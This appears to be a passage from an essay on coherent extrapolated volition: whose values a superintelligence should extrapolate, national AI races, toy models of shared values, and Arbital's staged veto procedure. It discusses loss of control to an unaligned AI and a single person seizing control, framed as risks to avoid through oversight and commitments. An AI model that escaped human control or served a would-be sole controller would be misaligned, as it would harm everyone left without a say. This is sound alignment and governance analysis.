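In the first two rows, Ana's country does better by being careful, whatever the rival does, so the near-coincidence claim and the acceptability claim both weaken the case for racing. In the last two rows, her country does better by racing, whatever the rival does. But if the rival's people reason the same way, both countries race, and Ana ends up worse off than if both had been careful.

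With these made-up risks, she has reason to race only if she rates the rival's world below about 47. If an unaligned AI's world is worth between 10 and 30 instead of 0, that threshold rises to between about 53 and 63, because losing control is then less of a disaster. Someone could therefore accept that the rival's world would be fairly good and still have a reason to race.

The third position, that people with different starting points end up with different values, doesn't automatically favour racing either. Ana's own leader also has a different starting point from hers, and if she would rate his ideal world at 2 as well, she is no better off if her country wins than if the rival does. Racing then mainly makes it more likely that nobody is in control. People who want their country to win often talk as if "we" would control the AI, but the controller might be one official or company head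 whose idealized values they have never considered.

Ana should also rate the world the rival would actually create, which may differ from his ideal world. She might rate Xi Jinping's idealized values at 80 but think he would never reflect, and rate his actual rule at 30. She could then agree with Habryka about idealized values and still want her country to race. Habryka's argument against racing also requires that the winner would reflect, or that his rule would be good enough without reflection.

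One commenter under Habryka's essay urged some good faith toward foreign rivals, because fear of them can otherwise be used to justify almost any acceleration at home. The commenter thought AI companies were already using this fear to get rid of regulation. Another commenter suggested building only AIs that have good values of their own, not ones that simply obey. Rivals could cooperate on choosing the virtues, and stealing such an AI would be less useful than stealing one that does whatever it is told. This commenter also argued that by the time anyone could build an obedient superintelligence, we would know much more about which AIs to trust, but no more about which humans to trust. Building only AIs with their own values would remove the human controller, but if the makers got the virtues wrong, it might also leave nobody able to correct the AI.

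### The argument for including everyone

Yudkowsky argues for extrapolating all of humanity's values partly on grounds of decency. The question on Arbital is what someone building a superintelligence could do if they were trying not to be a jerk. Having the AI give everyone a volcano lair because you think volcano lairs are neat isn't selfish, but it is still being a jerk to everybody who doesn't want one. Extrapolating only your own values and those of your friends has the same fault.

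The argument is also about avoiding a fight. Arbital gives the example of two scientists who disagree about the mass of the electron. Neither would let the other program his figure into an AI, and neither would accept the average. But they could agree to have the AI work out the mass from the evidence. Similarly, people who disagree about what is good might agree on a procedure for finding out what everyone would want.

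The comparison with the electron's mass is weaker than it looks, because the electron has one mass and people may not share one set of idealized values. Arbital allows for this possibility. Alice may expect her extrapolated volition to differ from Bob's, but she can't persuade Carol to support it over Bob's unless Carol expects Alice's to be closer to her own. Carol would do better to ask for a process that includes her too. Extrapolating everyone's volition is then a natural choice for them all to agree on, especially before anybody knows the results.

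The first toy model of value similarity, in which values add up, shows who would gain from such an agreement. Let a be the weight of the shared part of people's values (0.8 in the earlier example). If the AI extrapolates only its controller's values, the controller gets 1 and everyone else gets a². If it extrapolates everybody's values, everyone, including the controller, gets a.

| Shared part (a) | What the controller loses by including everyone | What each other person gains |
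|---|---|---|
| 0.99 | 0.01 | 0.01 |
| 0.8 | 0.20 | 0.16 |
| 0.5 | 0.50 | 0.25 |
| 0.1 | 0.90 | 0.09 |

If people's idealized values are nearly the same, whoever controls the AI gives up almost nothing by including everyone's, so even a slight wish to be fair should be enough reason to do so. If the values differ a lot, everyone else loses much more by being left out. But if people share hardly any values, the AI can't do much for them by averaging their wishes, and they might gain more if it divided the universe among them.

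The model also shows when the agreement would break down. Suppose a developer thinks he has a probability q of becoming the sole controller. If he cares only about his own score, he should refuse to include everyone when

q + (1 − q)a² > a, or q > a/(1 + a)

When a is 0.8, he should refuse an early agreement if he thinks his chance of winning is above 44%. When a is 0.5, the threshold is 33%. Almost everyone's chance is far below these figures, so almost everyone would gain from an early agreement, but the few people at the front of a race might not. The calculation leaves out the danger that a struggle for control ends with nobody in control, which gives even the front-runner a reason to settle.

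A commenter on Arbital's page objected that the natural way to prevent conflict would be to give each person enough influence that they have no reason to break the agreement, but equal weights would take away most of the influence that researchers, investors and regulators now have. The commenter also doubted that "everyone alive" was an obvious group. Rich people could ask for weights based on current influence, traditional people could ask to include everyone who has ever lived, and people with many children could ask to include future generations.

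The Arbital page now bases part of its answer on who could object. It leaves out the dead, who can't object, and animals, which don't fund AI projects. The AI can still protect animals or honour the dead if the extrapolated wishes of the living favour doing so. But the page includes young children and tribes that have never heard of AI, even though they can't object either, because they will live in the resulting future and ignoring them would be unkind. Because the choice of group depends partly on fairness, people who disagree about fairness may also disagree about whom to include.

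In Bostrom's parliament, a small group with strong wishes can prevail. According to Arbital, it is reasonable to make people who want to protect animals use up some of their own limited share of influence to do so. Otherwise the programmers would be favouring one group's values before the parliament had met.

### The case for extrapolating fewer people

A larger group may have trouble agreeing. In an old forum discussion of CEV, one participant pointed out that the AI needs a rule for how much agreement is enough, and that the rule can't come from CEV because CEV needs it to start. If the threshold is too high, a minority who think death is good for people could prevent everyone else from living longer. If it is too low, 99% of people could agree to kill the other 1% for fun. A small group of similar people would be less likely to have either problem.

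Another forum writer proposed extrapolating the values of Nobel Prize winners, except peace laureates. The AI would need detailed information about a few hundred minds instead of eight billion, and nobody would have to force unwilling people to take part. Critics replied that great scientists aren't especially moral, and that extrapolation already makes people smarter. One worried about relying on a group of similar people with unusually large egos. Agreement among them would also be poor evidence of what other people want, for the same reason that agreement among analytic philosophers would be.

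A larger group is also more likely to include someone who wants to hurt the others. Thomas Cederborg noticed that in Bostrom's parliament, a cruel 1% could demand the whole universe if failed talks gave them a chance of becoming dictator. *A problem shared by many different alignment targets* argues that several proposals share a flaw that comes from the basic idea of building an AI that does what a group wants. But a smaller group isn't automatically safer. If 1% of people are cruel, a group of ten chosen at random has about a 10% chance of including at least one of them. Cruel people would then have at least a tenth of the influence, compared with a hundredth if the AI extrapolated everyone.

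Some people who favor extrapolating only a small group's values say that the group would respect everyone else's wishes anyway. A participant in the forum discussion pointed out that if this gives nearly the same result as extrapolating all of humanity, it can't be much safer. Supporters who think it is safer must expect humanity's idealized values to contain something terrible that the small group's don't. They would then be choosing the small group to overrule other people. That might be justified if the others wanted to torture someone, but the supporters would have to defend their choice as overruling them.

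The argument also gives each member of the small group a reason to want to be the only controller. As another participant observed, your own extrapolated volition already gives other people's wishes exactly as much weight as you would want on reflection. So by your own standards, adding anybody else can only make the result worse.

Arbital proposes a compromise for people who fear that most of humanity might be selfish. Suppose 90% of people would vote, even after reflection, to let anyone create artificial people and hurt them. The AI would proceed in stages:

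1. It extrapolates everyone.
2. It extrapolates the people who contributed to the project and asks them only whether the first result is acceptable. They can't edit it.
3. If they reject it, the AI extrapolates everyone again, leaving out the parts of people that would ignore others' welfare if they had unchecked power.
4. The extrapolated contributors vote on the new result, and if they reject that too, the AI shuts down safely.

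The AI also removes strategic thinking from the votes, so that contributors don't reject a tolerable result in the hope of a better one. Someone whose ruthless side the AI left out in the third stage would have little ground for complaint, because he could hardly demand in fairness that others consider his wishes if he would have ignored theirs.

A single controller could use the same procedure and keep only a veto, which would let him stop humanity from creating a world he found horrible but not impose his own. This would work well if he were Ana or Ben. If he were Dmitri, he would reject every world in which his opponents didn't suffer, and after the AI shut down, he could build another that simply obeyed him.

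Arbital presents CEV as a plan for a project's second AI, after the first has carried out some limited task that removes the immediate danger. Whoever controls the first AI has to keep the promise to build the second. Arbital therefore suggests setting up commitments and checks before anyone knows who might have to give up power. Davidson wants AI companies to publish what they know about their systems' dangers, and to keep humans overseeing each research team's work even after AI does most of it. Such measures could prevent one person from gaining control, and they don't depend on anyone's idealized values being good.
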